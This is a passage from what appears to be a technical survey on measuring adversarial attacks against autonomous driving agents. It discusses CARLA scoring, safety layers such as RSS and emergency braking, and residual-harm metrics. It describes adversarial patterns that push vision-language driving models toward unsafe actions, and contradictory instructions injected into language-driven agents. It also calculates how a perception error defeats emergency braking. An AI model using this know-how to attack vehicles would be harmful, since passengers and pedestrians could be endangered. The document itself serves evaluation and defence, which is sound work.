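| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 27.5 | 35.7 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 34.3 | 45.5 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 34.3 | 45.5 |
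| Scenario timeout | 0.70 | 0.40 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 34.3 | 45.5 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 51.2 | 57.1 |

A single infraction lowers the score by about the same amount in versions 2.0 and 2.1, but repeated infractions lower it much less in 2.1. The organisers of the CARLA Leaderboard changed the formula because competitors had found that they could score higher by stopping partway than by finishing the route. Suppose a car hits one vehicle in every fifth of the route. In version 2.0, it scores 12.0 if it stops after the first fifth, 14.4 if it stops after the second and 7.8 if it finishes. In version 2.1, the corresponding scores are 11.8, 16.7 and 22.2, so the car scores higher if it keeps driving. The organisers advise against comparing scores between the two versions.

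CARLA has no penalty factor or coefficient for off-road driving. The distance a car covers off the road just doesn't count towards its score. If an attack pushes a car onto the pavement for 10 metres of a one-kilometre route and the car hits nothing, it loses about one point, although a pedestrian might consider this a very serious failure.

The Leaderboard averages the driving score over all routes, so readers can't calculate a study's driving score from its average completion and average penalty. For example, a car that completes one route but hits a pedestrian scores 50 on that route. If it then completes 20% of a second route without an infraction, it scores 20 there. Its average score is 35, but multiplying its average completion (60%) by its average penalty (0.75) gives 45.

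### Success rate and slow driving

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) created Bench2Drive partly because closed-loop tests in CARLA relied on a few fixed sets of routes. Bench2Drive's 220 routes are each about 150 metres long, according to *Judge, Then Drive* (2026). Each short route tests one difficult situation, so an agent that fails on one route can still attempt the other 219.

*Bench2Drive* builds on Leaderboard 2.0, and its users still multiply the penalty factors, as in *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026). Bench2Drive and Leaderboard 2.1 scores therefore come from different formulas, even when both are labelled "driving score".

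Bench2Drive also reports a success rate. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines this as the share of routes that the car completes in time without breaking a traffic rule. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models* rules out only "safety-critical" infractions. Both papers use the standard Bench2Drive protocol, so the definitions may differ only in wording. Under either one, a car that hits a pedestrian and a car that stops safely halfway both count as one failure, so the success rate can't rank the crash above or below the stop.

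Slow driving makes scores harder to compare. Each time the car completes a quarter of the route, the Leaderboard compares its speed with that of nearby traffic. If the car is too slow, the Leaderboard multiplies the penalty term by a factor that can be as low as 0.70 in version 2.0. A car that drives too slowly for the whole route but commits no other infraction could receive this maximum penalty four times and score 24, compared with 60 for a car that drives at normal speed and hits a vehicle.

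Bench2Drive leaves speed out of the driving score and reports it separately as "efficiency", which compares the car's speed with that of surrounding traffic at 20 points along the route. *Hydra-NeXt* (2025) explains that the benchmark also allows more time. The Hydra-NeXt model therefore has two driving scores in the comparison by Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 65.89 under the Leaderboard's protocol and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's. Its success rate barely changes, from 48.2% to 50.0%, or about four routes out of 220. Most of the 8-point difference in driving score comes from how the two protocols treat the same slow driving, though the published figures don't separate the effect of the speed penalty from that of the longer time limit.

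An attack that makes the car crawl could therefore greatly lower the driving score under one protocol and barely change it under the other. Reports of attacks tested on Bench2Drive need to include the efficiency figure as well as the driving score. The benchmark's comfort score is less reliable, because *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found errors in the code that calculates it.

### When a crash scores higher than a safe stop

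Suppose an agent scores 100 on a route in its clean run. Under one attack, the car hits another vehicle but carries on to the destination. Under a different attack, the car stops safely after 55% of the route and stays there until the code ends the run. With the factors from Leaderboard 2.0, the scores are:

crash: 100 × 0.60 = 60

safe stop: 55 × 1 = 55

The crash also scores higher in version 2.1, with 58.8 points to 55. The speed check makes no difference because the car is driving normally when it passes the first two quarters of the route, and it never reaches the third.

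A stopped car can strand its passenger or cause a collision behind it, and an attacker may want that. But this is a different kind of harm from hitting another vehicle, and the reader can't tell from a loss of 40 or 45 points which one occurred.

This is a particular problem for measuring safety layers. If an emergency brake turns the crash into the safe stop, the driving score falls from 60 to 55. A researcher looking only at the score would conclude that the brake had made the attack slightly more harmful.

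The result also depends on where the car stops and what it hits. A safe stop at 65% of the route scores higher than the crash, and one at 55% scores lower, although the two stops may be equally safe. Hitting a pedestrian and completing the route scores 50, so a safe stop scores higher than that only if the car has completed more than half the route. The formula has no term for impact speed or fault, so a light bump in a queue lowers the score as much as a high-speed collision.

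Averaging can then hide the crash. If the attack causes one vehicle collision in ten otherwise perfect drives, the average driving score falls from 100 to 96. This 4-point drop is smaller than the typical variation between random seeds, so a reader could easily mistake it for chance.

Attack reports therefore need to list infractions separately. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides measures of the whole system into safety (such as collision rate), functionality (such as route completion) and etiquette (such as average acceleration). This division suits attacks because it separates collisions from unfinished routes. The Leaderboard's log already contains most of what such a report needs: collisions with pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects, broken traffic rules, the share of the route completed, and the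 reason each run ended.

The number of drives and the distance covered should appear next to the counts. The Leaderboard converts infractions into events per kilometre, which can be misleading when an attack shortens the drives. For example, one collision in ten one-kilometre drives without an attack is a rate of 0.1 per kilometre. If the attack stops every car after 100 metres and there is still one collision in ten drives, the rate rises to 1 per kilometre.

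### Patterns on advertising panels

Fernandez and colleagues tested their patterns in CARLA but did not use the Leaderboard's measures. They compared three vision-language models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, each with a single front camera. In one scenario, the car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian is crossing, with the pattern on a bus shelter. In the other, the car drives at 85 km/h on a highway with a concrete barrier on its right, and the pattern is on a billboard.

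The researchers took 8–12 frames from each trial, half a second apart, and counted those in which the model recommended the attacker's chosen action. On the highway, the models recommended that action, a right turn towards the barrier, in 75.6–81.7% of frames. At the crosswalk, where the attacker's chosen action was to accelerate, they recommended it in 68.4–73.1% of frames. The researchers don't report how many trials they ran.

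The study also doesn't report collisions, infractions or route completion, and it describes no safety layer. Although the experiment is closed-loop, its measure is an open-loop kind, because it scores what the model recommended rather than what happened to the car. It's unclear whether the car acted on the recommendations. At a constant 85 km/h, the car would pass the billboard about 3.4 seconds after the pattern came into view. That leaves time for about 7 frames, fewer than the 8–12 reported. The car may have slowed down, or the distances and intervals may be approximate. A collision count would have made it much easier to tell what the car did.

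The study's measure of duration is a better guide to possible harm. The longest unbroken series of unsafe recommendations averaged between 6.2 and 7.8 frames, or roughly three to four seconds. In three seconds, a car at 30 km/h covers 25 metres. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a filter requiring agreement over 3–5 frames would not stop the attack. That seems plausible for a filter that receives only the model's recommendations, but they didn't test one. The conclusion doesn't extend to safety layers with their own sensors. At 30 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 6 metres, so an emergency brake that detected the pedestrian by radar might still prevent the collision.

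With the pattern present, Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 21.2% of frames, down from 92.3%. LeapVAD still mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames, yet it recommended accelerating in 68.4%. These figures total 116.6%, so in at least 16.6% of frames LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian and still recommended accelerating. This suggests that restoring the model's ability to see the pedestrian is not enough to make it brake.

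However, the researchers measured detection by searching the model's text for words such as "pedestrian" and "crossing", so a sentence such as "there are no pedestrians crossing" would count as a detection. Some of the overlap may therefore come from frames in which the model missed the pedestrian.

### Altered instructions

*ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) uses the Leaderboard's measures to test how altered instructions affect two language-driven agents, *LMDrive* (2023) and *BEVDriver* (2025). LMDrive takes a written instruction and sensor data and outputs control signals. BEVDriver combines camera images with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and predicts waypoints for a PID controller to follow.

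Both agents drove on LangAuto, a CARLA benchmark that covers eight towns and 21 combinations of weather and daylight, and on a shorter version called LangAuto-Tiny. The researchers reworded each route's instructions, removed details such as the direction of a turn, added typing errors, or replaced the instructions with a contradictory order to ignore the navigation. Only the contradictory orders are clearly attacks. An ordinary passenger could give the other three kinds of instruction, so they are a useful comparison.

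Each kind of change had eight versions, so each agent drove every route under 32 altered sets of instructions as well as the original. Map, weather, traffic density and random seed stayed the same. The researchers don't give the number of routes, so the total number of runs is unknown. They describe no safety layer for either agent.

| Agent and benchmark | Original | Reworded | Details removed | Typing errors | Contradictory order |
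|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive, Tiny | 70.4 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 36.8 |
| BEVDriver, Tiny | 70.2 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 37.7 |
| LMDrive, full | 35.6 | 40.8 | 28.5 | 45.1 | 31.2 |
| BEVDriver, full | 48.9 | 43.3 | 31.3 | 42.8 | 34.7 |

In the table, contradictory orders roughly halved both agents' average driving scores on LangAuto-Tiny, but this does not necessarily mean that the cars drove more dangerously. Nearly all of the fall in BEVDriver's score came from unfinished routes. Its average route completion fell from 81.3% to 43.3%, while its infraction penalty barely changed, from 0.874 to 0.861. Multiplying the new completion by the old penalty gives about 38, almost exactly the score under attack.

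Many of these drives ended because the car left the planned route. If an attacker orders the car to turn right instead of left, and the car makes a safe and legal right turn, the code ends the run once the car is more than 30 metres from the route. The attacker has taken control of the journey, which is a serious security failure, but the result is a wrong turn, not a crash. The study doesn't count collisions separately, so readers can't tell how many of the attacked drives ended in physical harm.

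On the full benchmark, BEVDriver's infraction penalty improved under every kind of altered instruction, from 0.820 to between 0.897 and 0.957. Hamid and colleagues attribute a similar improvement in a second experiment to shorter drives, because a car that leaves its route early has less time to commit infractions. Shorter drives probably explain only part of the improvement. With reworded instructions, average completion fell from 59.7% to 45.2%. If infractions were spread evenly along the route, that drop would raise the penalty term from 0.820 to only about 0.86, but the term rose to 0.957. The most difficult situations may come late in the routes, or the altered instructions may have changed how the car drove. Separate counts of infractions, with their positions, would help distinguish these explanations.

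On the full benchmark, typing errors raised LMDrive's score by 9.4 points and rewording raised it by 5.1. In a repeat of the experiment with altered instructions written by GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, typing errors lowered the score by 5.0 points. This 14-point difference between the two sets of typing errors may mean that LMDrive is very sensitive to exact wording, or that its score varies a lot between runs. The study reports no repeated runs with the original instructions, which would show how much the score varies when the text stays the same.

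The contradictory orders also had a much weaker effect on BEVDriver when GPT-4o wrote them, lowering its LangAuto-Tiny score by 12.8 points, compared with 32.5 for the first set. An average over eight versions of an order is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve, since they need only one that works. Hamid and colleagues recommend reporting route completion and the worst fall in driving score. Those are sensible measures of whether an agent follows its instructions, but they aren't enough to measure safety, because a car that hits someone and drives on can still complete 100% of its route.

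### What other simulators record

CARLA's main advantage for attack studies is its detailed log of traffic-rule infractions. The simulator stores the exact position of every lane, traffic light and road user, so the scoring code can detect violations without inferring them from camera images. It also renders the whole scene from a three-dimensional model, so it can show what the agent would see wherever an attack sends the car.

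MetaDrive is a lighter simulator that generates new road layouts and can also load recorded ones. It reports whether the car arrived, crashed or left the road, and it can penalize the agent for unsafe events as they happen. This makes it convenient for training by trial and error. Its usual results contain less detail about traffic rules than CARLA's log.

AlpaSim, the simulator used in the text-corruption experiments on Alpamayo, starts from real recorded drives. Each drive comes with a human driver's path as a reference, which CARLA's scripted routes lack. AlpaSim uses neural rendering, in which a model fitted to the recorded camera images produces views from new positions. These views look more like real camera images than CARLA's do, which matters for attacks that use printed patterns. But neural rendering generally becomes less accurate as the car moves away from the recorded path, which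 a successful attack may cause it to do.

Researchers can also record data that CARLA's scoring code does not. *METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a testing platform that connects CARLA to a driving cockpit and to real vehicles. The platform can record each takeover by a human driver, as well as the driver's eye movements and brain activity. The Leaderboard's log has no entry for takeovers, so a drive in which a human or a safety layer intervened several times to prevent failure can look the same as one that required no intervention.

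## How rule-based safety layers change a driving command

To find out whether a safety layer stopped an attack, a researcher needs to know what information the layer receives, what test it applies, which command it substitutes and which dangers it can't detect. The table gives these for four common types of layer.

| Safety layer | Input | Test | Substituted action | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
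| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) | Positions and speeds of nearby road users | Is the gap smaller than a calculated safe distance? | Braking, or steering parallel to the lane | Road users that are missing or misplaced in its input |
| Automatic emergency braking (AEB) | Gap and closing speed to the vehicle ahead | Is the time to collision below a threshold? | Braking in stages | Danger from the side, or a vehicle that is very close but not getting closer |
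| Fixed command limits | The command itself | Is the value outside a permitted range? | Blocking or reducing the command | Harmful commands within the range |
| Route-following rule | Waypoints, GPS position and next route point | Do the waypoints point too far away from the route? | Steering toward the next route point | Speed, obstacles and small errors in direction |

Each layer can respond differently to the same traffic situation. Suppose the agent's car is going 50 mph (22.4 metres per second) on a straight road, behind a car going a steady 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), so the gap shrinks by 8.9 metres every second. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used these speeds to test OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program with public code.

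A printed pattern on the back of the slower car can make the model overestimate the gap. Chen and colleagues simulated this by adding an error directly to the model's output, using values from earlier research. The error was 10 metres for true gaps between 25 and 80 metres, 15 metres for gaps between 20 and 25 metres, and 38 metres for gaps below 20 metres.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) set out RSS, a set of formulas for safe distances and required responses. RSS is meant to guarantee that a car will not cause an accident, but a car that follows it perfectly can still be hit from behind while waiting at a red light. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes RSS as a set of rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone on the road followed them.

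The safe following distance is based on a worst case in which the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind accelerates as hard as it can during its response time, then brakes only as hard as it can be relied on to brake. If the two cars reach the same speed, the car ahead is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so comparing their stopping distances is enough.

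*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the resulting formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ is the speed of the car ahead. The response time is ρ (rho), a is the maximum acceleration of the car behind during that time, b₁ is the minimum braking assumed for the car behind, and b₂ is the maximum braking of the car ahead. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

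Take a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the agent's car and 8 for the car ahead. The agent's car covers 11.4 metres before it starts to brake and another 68.2 metres before it stops. The car ahead stops in 11.2 metres. The safe distance is therefore

d = 11.4 + 68.2 − 11.2 ≈ 68 metres

This result depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the agent's car could reliably brake at 8 metres per second squared, 34 metres would be enough. A longer distance gives more protection, but it also makes the car brake more often in ordinary traffic, because other drivers will keep pulling into the gap.

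When the gap becomes too small, RSS requires the car to make a "proper response". A following car must brake at b₁ or harder once the response time is over. RSS has similar rules for oncoming cars and also defines a safe distance to the side. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which checks RSS with formal proofs, explains that two cars driving toward each other in one lane share responsibility for avoiding a collision. The formula for that case assumes that both cars accelerate for the full response time before braking.

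Intel's claim that RSS ensures a self-driving system "will not issue a command that would lead to an accident" is true only if the input is correct and the assumptions about braking hold. RSS cannot detect a pedestrian that the perception software missed, and on an icy road the car may be unable to brake at 4 metres per second squared. Intel's *C++ library for integrating Responsibility Sensitive Safety (RSS) with automated driving maps* says that the user usually has to provide the input from whatever the system knows about its surroundings. If that knowledge comes from the model under attack, RSS will base its calculations on false numbers.

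### RSS in CARLA

CARLA includes Intel's library, but researchers have to build the RSS feature explicitly, according to CARLA's *Sensors reference*. The RSS sensor checks the car's situation relative to each nearby road user and combines the results into a set of permitted accelerations. The restrictor then changes the throttle, brake and steering to fit them. It acts only if the researcher's program passes the command through it, so a drive can produce RSS data without an RSS shield.

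CARLA's documentation page *RSS* states that the simulator gives the RSS sensor "ground truth data of the surroundings", meaning the true state of other road users and traffic lights. The code in CARLA's *RssCheck.cpp* takes each object's position, size and speed directly from the simulator, so the sensor doesn't measure anything itself. A pattern that hides a pedestrian from the camera doesn't affect this sensor, and neither does a 38-metre error in the model's estimate of a gap.

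The default settings are more cautious than those in the example above. They use a response time of 1 second and an acceleration of 3.5 metres per second squared, with the same braking values of 4 and 8. For a car travelling at 50 mph behind one at 30 mph, they raise the safe distance from 68 to 96 metres. Studies need to state their parameters, because two research teams could both report using RSS while one team's shield started to brake more than three seconds before the other's.

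The restrictor in CARLA's *RssRestrictor.cpp* is fairly crude. When RSS requires the car to slow down, the restrictor sets the throttle to zero and calculates a brake value from the car's mass and wheels. This value replaces the agent's own brake command, even if the agent was braking harder, so the restrictor could in principle weaken an emergency stop.

When RSS forbids movement to one side, the restrictor measures the angle between the car's motion and the lane, and turns the wheels by the same angle in the opposite direction. It steers slightly harder if the car is already crossing the edge. This stops the drift but does not return the car to the middle of its lane. CARLA's description of the method is "only a very rough solution".

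The restrictor lets some commands through unchanged. If RSS permits the car to accelerate gently, the restrictor does not limit the throttle, and a comment in the code marks this as work still to do. The safe-distance formula assumes that the car never exceeds a certain acceleration, so a misled model that commands full throttle can violate that assumption. The restrictor also does nothing when the car is in reverse.

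Several other settings can make the shield weaker than a reader would expect:

- The check that keeps the car on the road is off by default. With it off, an attack that steers the car off an empty road may meet no resistance from RSS.
- RSS always checks the car against an assumed route, and the sensor picks a random one unless the researcher supplies it. At a junction, the shield could be checking a right turn while the agent turns left.
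- If a check fails, CARLA's example program sends the agent's original command to the car. An error in the shield therefore removes the protection and doesn't stop the car.
- Older versions lack some checks. CARLA's *RSS Sensor*, an earlier page, lists pedestrians as a future improvement, so a shield from that time would not have braked for someone on a crosswalk.

A study that uses this shield should therefore report the version and these settings, and confirm that the restrictor was active.

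### Automatic emergency braking

AEB uses much less information than RSS. It needs only the gap to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed, which together give the time to collision (TTC). Chen and colleagues implemented an AEB with three stages of braking, each with a threshold that depends on the car's own speed V in metres per second.

| Threshold for TTC | Braking | Threshold at 50 mph | Corresponding gap behind a car at 30 mph |
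|---|---|---|---|
| V / 3.8 | 90% | 5.9 s | 53 m |
| V / 5.8 | 95% | 3.9 s | 34 m |
| V / 9.8 | 100% | 2.3 s | 20 m |

Dividing a speed by a deceleration gives the time needed to stop, so the last threshold is the time the car would need to stop at 9.8 metres per second squared, which is about the limit for good tyres on a dry road. The thresholds leave a margin because the car ahead is usually moving, and the agent's car only has to match its speed, which takes less time than stopping.

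The safety layer can also sound a warning to the driver. Chen and colleagues set the warning to sound when the TTC falls below the sum of the driver's reaction time (assumed to be 2.5 seconds) and the time needed to brake to a stop.

Now suppose the slower car has just pulled in from the next lane, and the true gap is 18 metres. The TTC is 18 / 8.9, or 2.0 seconds. This is below the last threshold of 2.3 seconds, so full braking starts at once. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the agent's car would match the speed of the car ahead after closing only 5 metres of the gap.

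If the AEB takes its distance from the model under attack, that distance includes the same 38-metre error. The AEB then calculates a TTC of 6.3 seconds from a gap of 56 metres. This is above even the first threshold of 5.9 seconds, so the AEB does not brake.

The brake would come on about 0.4 seconds later, when the true gap has fallen to 14.6 metres, but it would not help much. Slowing down raises the calculated TTC and lowers the threshold, so an AEB that applies these formulas literally would release the brake almost immediately, then brake and release repeatedly. If nothing else slowed the car, it would hit the vehicle ahead at a closing speed of about 7 metres per second, compared with 8.9 without any AEB. A real AEB might keep braking once it had started, which would slow the car more.

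RSS would do somewhat better with the same false distance because it requires a larger gap. It requires 68 metres, so it would brake straight away at a false reading of 56 metres. But it would stop braking too early, because the required distance shrinks as the car slows down. By the same kind of calculation, the cars would collide at a closing speed of about 3.6 metres per second.

AEB can also miss a hazard even when its input is correct. If one car is following another at a distance of 2 metres and both are travelling at 50 mph, the closing speed is zero and the AEB does nothing. RSS would require a gap of 48 metres, because it allows for the possibility that the car ahead will brake. An attack that makes the agent follow too closely could therefore create a serious hazard without triggering the AEB.

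### Fixed limits on acceleration and steering

The simplest safety layer checks only the command. OpenPilot has one on the device that connects it to the car's internal network. This device was not available in simulation, so Chen and colleagues copied its logic into software. Their version blocks any command to accelerate at more than 2 metres per second squared or brake at more than 3.5.

This layer uses no information about the road, so an attacker can't deceive it with a printed pattern, but it also can't detect a harmful command that falls within the limits. In the example with an 18-metre gap, a misled model could command the car to accelerate at exactly 2 metres per second squared. The layer would allow this, and the car would hit the vehicle ahead in 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.0 seconds at constant speed.

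Fixed limits on steering have a similar problem. They can prevent a violent swerve, but any practical limit has to allow enough steering for a car to follow a bend with a radius of 400 metres at 50 mph. If an attack produces the same steering on a straight road at that speed, a car that starts in the middle of a 3.4-metre lane reaches the lane line in about 1.1 seconds.

Safety layers also differ in what they do with a command they reject. Suppose the agent commands braking at 6 metres per second squared and the layer permits at most 3.5. The layer could reduce the braking to 3.5, or it could block the command and use another, perhaps the previous one, which might have been to accelerate. Chen and colleagues describe their layer as blocking unsafe commands but do not specify what the car does instead. Studies should report how the layer replaces rejected commands, since the two designs could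 produce very different drives under the same attack.

### Rules that steer toward the planned route

Two CARLA agents, NEAT and TCP, have the route-following rule described earlier, which steers toward the next GPS target when the waypoints point too far away from it. According to Wong and colleagues, each agent has its own settings for the deviations and distances at which the rule applies.

The rule's protection depends on a correct GPS signal. If an attacker could alter GPS, which Wong and colleagues assume is impossible, the rule might steer the car toward a false target even when the model was right.

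A rule-based layer does not correct deviations below its threshold. Suppose an agent's rule ignores differences of up to 10 degrees. A pattern that turns the waypoints by 5 degrees would move a car travelling at 10 metres per second sideways by 0.87 metres every second, enough to reach the lane line in under a second. If the target is 30 metres ahead, a sideways shift of 0.8 metres changes the direction to it by only 1.5 degrees, so the rule would be slow to respond as the car left its lane.

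The target can also lie around a corner. If the car is 15 metres before a junction and the next target is 15 metres along the road to the right, a straight line from the car to the target cuts across the corner, possibly over the pavement. The model's waypoints might correctly go straight ahead before turning, and the rule could replace them with a worse direction. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPS-based rules caused driving errors without any attack, although other causes may have been involved.

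This rule also has no information about obstacles. A car that steers around a broken-down truck has to leave the direct line to its target, so a strict rule might steer it back toward the truck. Route-following rules therefore work best alongside another layer that can detect objects. Wong and colleagues tested with several agents how much these rules reduced the effect of real attacks in CARLA.

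### Why the source of information matters

With the same code and thresholds, the AEB in the example either brakes fully or doesn't brake at all at 18 metres, depending only on where it gets the distance. A study that says only that "AEB was active" leaves out the source of the distance, which is the most important fact about the AEB's protection.

Chen and colleagues note that some cars feed automatic emergency braking (AEB) from the same model that the driving software uses, some give it separate sensors, and some switch it off when driver assistance is on. They simulated all three arrangements, and the AEB prevented far more forward collisions with separate input than with shared input. They describe the separate source as secure and don't mention noise or missed detections, so a real radar would probably do slightly worse.

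A safety layer may also share only some of its inputs with the driving agent. An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system might measure distance by radar but use the camera to decide whether an object is a vehicle. A pattern that hides the vehicle from the camera could then stop the AEB from braking, even though the radar distance is correct. For each value that a safety layer uses, a study should state which sensor or program supplies it and whether the attack can alter it.

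CARLA's RSS sensor is an extreme case because it takes its data from the simulator itself. This data is more accurate than any real sensor's and includes pedestrians no real sensor could see, such as one behind a parked van. A test with this shield therefore measures how well the rules work when perception is perfect, and the result is an upper bound on the protection the shield would provide on the road. If it reduces collisions from 20 to 2 in such a test, the same shield with real sensors would be unlikely to do better and might do much worse.

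The bound applies only to one set of parameters and to CARLA's rough restrictor, so a car with better control over its brakes and steering might avoid one or both of the remaining two collisions. An inaccurate shield could also prevent a collision by luck, for example by braking for an object that doesn't exist. An attack on real sensors could make the shield brake needlessly and strand the car, but a test that gives the shield perfect data from the simulator can't show this.

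A test with perfect data is still worth running because it rules out sensor error. If the car crashes, the fault lies in the rules, the parameters or the way the shield applies its response. A second test in which the shield uses the agent's own detections would show how much of the protection depends on perfect perception.

### When safety layers disagree

Many cars have several safety layers, and two of them may conflict. A common solution is to give each layer a priority. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, AEB had the highest priority and the fixed command limits had the lowest, with the human driver in between.

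The order in which AEB and the command limits are applied makes a large difference when the car has to stop quickly. Suppose a car travelling at 50 mph detects a stationary vehicle 50 metres ahead. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 31 metres. If the command limits came last and capped braking at 3.5 metres per second squared, the car would need 71 metres to stop and would hit the vehicle at about 27 mph. Giving AEB priority over the limits avoids this, but a false alarm from AEB can then make the car brake at full force.

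A conflict between AEB and the driver is harder to resolve. Suppose an attack turns the car 2 degrees toward the lane line and also hides the distance to the car ahead. The AEB has its own sensor, so it still brakes hard. The car needs 31 metres to stop from 50 mph, and over that distance it moves 1.1 metres sideways. If it has only 0.8 metres of space on each side, as in the earlier example, it crosses the line before it stops. The driver could prevent this by steering back, unless the AEB takes control of the whole command.

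In simulations by Chen and colleagues, when an attack altered both distance and steering, the driver alone prevented more accidents than the driver and AEB together. They think this happened because the AEB overrode the driver. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test a version in which the AEB controlled only the brakes and left the steering to the driver. That test would show whether the problem was the AEB itself or the amount of control it had.

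An agent can also combine the layers' commands instead of ranking the layers in a fixed order. For speed, it could use the lowest throttle and the hardest braking that any layer outputs. This is usually the cautious choice, though it increases the risk of a collision from behind. Steering has no equivalent, because neither direction is more cautious in general. If the RSS command is to steer left, away from a car alongside, and the route-following command is to steer right, toward the next GPS target, averaging the two may neither avoid the car nor follow the route.

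Layers can also block each other without causing a crash. With the broken-down truck, a route-following rule might keep steering the car back toward the truck while RSS keeps braking to avoid it. The car would then stay where it was, even though both layers were working as designed. CARLA would record this as an unfinished route with no collision.

If each layer changes the command it receives from the previous one, the last layer in the code determines the final command, whether or not anyone intended to give it priority. Researchers who add a shield to an existing agent therefore need to state where they put it. Recording the command before and after each layer would also show which layers changed it and whether a later layer undid an earlier change.

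## Defining residual harm with four kinds of run

A car that crashes under attack might have crashed anyway, and one that avoids a crash may have been saved by its safety layer, another part of the agent or luck. A researcher needs four sets of runs, or arms, to separate these possibilities: clean and attacked driving, each with the safety layer off and on. No agreed standard seems to exist for calculating residual harm from such runs, so the definitions here are a proposal.

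### The four arms

| | Layer off | Layer on |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | C₀ | C₁ |
| Attacked | A₀ | A₁ |

Each symbol in the table is the rate of one kind of harm, such as the share of runs with a collision. Five quantities follow from the four rates:

- attack-caused harm without the layer = A₀ − C₀
- residual harm = A₁ − C₁
- protection under attack = A₀ − A₁
- the layer's effect on clean driving = C₁ − C₀
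- share of attack-caused harm removed = 1 − (A₁ − C₁) / (A₀ − C₀)

The share removed is meaningful only if the attack clearly increases harm when the layer is off. Otherwise the calculation divides by a number near zero and can give almost any result.

All four kinds of run should use the same routes, traffic, weather and random seeds. If the attacked runs have a printed pattern on a billboard, the clean runs should have an ordinary advertisement on the same billboard. In runs with the safety layer off, its code can still execute and log what it would have done, as long as its commands don't reach the car.

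The same seed gives two runs the same starting conditions, but the traffic can diverge as soon as one car moves differently. In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,870 vehicles, some of which sent false messages about their position or movement. In one sequence, a false message made a stationary car move off. That car then truthfully broadcast its movement, and another car responded by moving off too.

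Knock-on effects like this are part of the harm an attack causes, but diverging traffic also adds chance differences. Four of the ten attack cases had fewer collisions than the clean case, by up to six, and those attacks probably didn't make the roads safer. The researchers ran each case once, so studies of this kind need more seeds before anyone can interpret small differences.

### An invented example

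Suppose a researcher tests an attack with 200 runs in each arm. The numbers in this table are invented. In a failed route, the car hits nothing but doesn't reach its destination, so each run appears in exactly one row.

| Result | Clean, layer off | Attacked, layer off | Clean, layer on | Attacked, layer on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 3% (6 runs) | 45% (90) | 1% (2) | 7% (14) |
| Failed route | 4% (8) | 20% (40) | 8% (16) | 46% (92) |
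| Route completed without a collision | 93% (186) | 35% (70) | 91% (182) | 47% (94) |

Without the layer, the attack raises the collision rate from 3% to 45%, an increase of 42 percentage points. With the layer, the attack raises it from 1% to 7%, so the residual harm is 6 points. The layer therefore removes 86% of the collisions caused by the attack (1 − 6/42). It lowers the collision rate by 38 points under attack (45 − 7) and by 2 points in clean driving (3 − 1).

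The result for failed routes is much worse. The attack raises the rate of failed routes by 16 points without the layer and by 38 points with it, so the layer more than doubles this harm. Under attack, the layer reduces collisions by 38 points but increases failed routes by 26, so only 12 more runs in every hundred reach the destination without a collision.

If the researcher combined the two kinds of harm, the attack would raise the failure rate by 58 percentage points without the layer and 44 points with it, so the layer would have removed only 24% of the attack-caused failures. Both 86% and 24% are correct, but they measure different harms, and reporting only one is misleading. Most people would prefer a stall to a crash, but an attacker who wants to block a road would do better against the car with the safety layer.

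### What goes wrong when an arm is missing

Of the four kinds of run, researchers seem to leave out clean driving with the layer on most often. Without it, the researcher in the example might subtract the clean rate with the layer off and report a residual harm of 7 − 3 = 4 points instead of 6. The results would also omit the 4 points of extra failed routes that the layer causes in ordinary driving.

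Chen and colleagues report results for three of the four kinds of run with OpenPilot. Without an attack or a safety layer, OpenPilot had an accident in 12 of 120 runs, 10 of them in a scenario where the car ahead suddenly brakes to a stop. With an attack on the estimated distance and no safety layer, it had an accident in every run.

One layer they tested was a learned backup controller, which received correct sensor data and took over when its commands differed too much from OpenPilot's. With it, accidents fell to 67.5% of runs, which the researchers report as 32.5% prevented. But some accidents would have happened without the attack. If the backup left the clean accident rate at 10%, it removed 36% of the attack-caused accidents, but if it prevented every clean accident, it removed only 25%.

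The share removed also has a weakness, because it rises when the layer causes crashes in clean driving. If the clean collision rate with the layer on were 7% in the invented example, residual harm would be zero and the share removed would be 100%, even though the layer had more than doubled clean collisions. Reports of the share should therefore always include the layer's effect on clean driving. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which tests a monitor against faulty high-level commands, includes false rejections among its measures for a similar reason.

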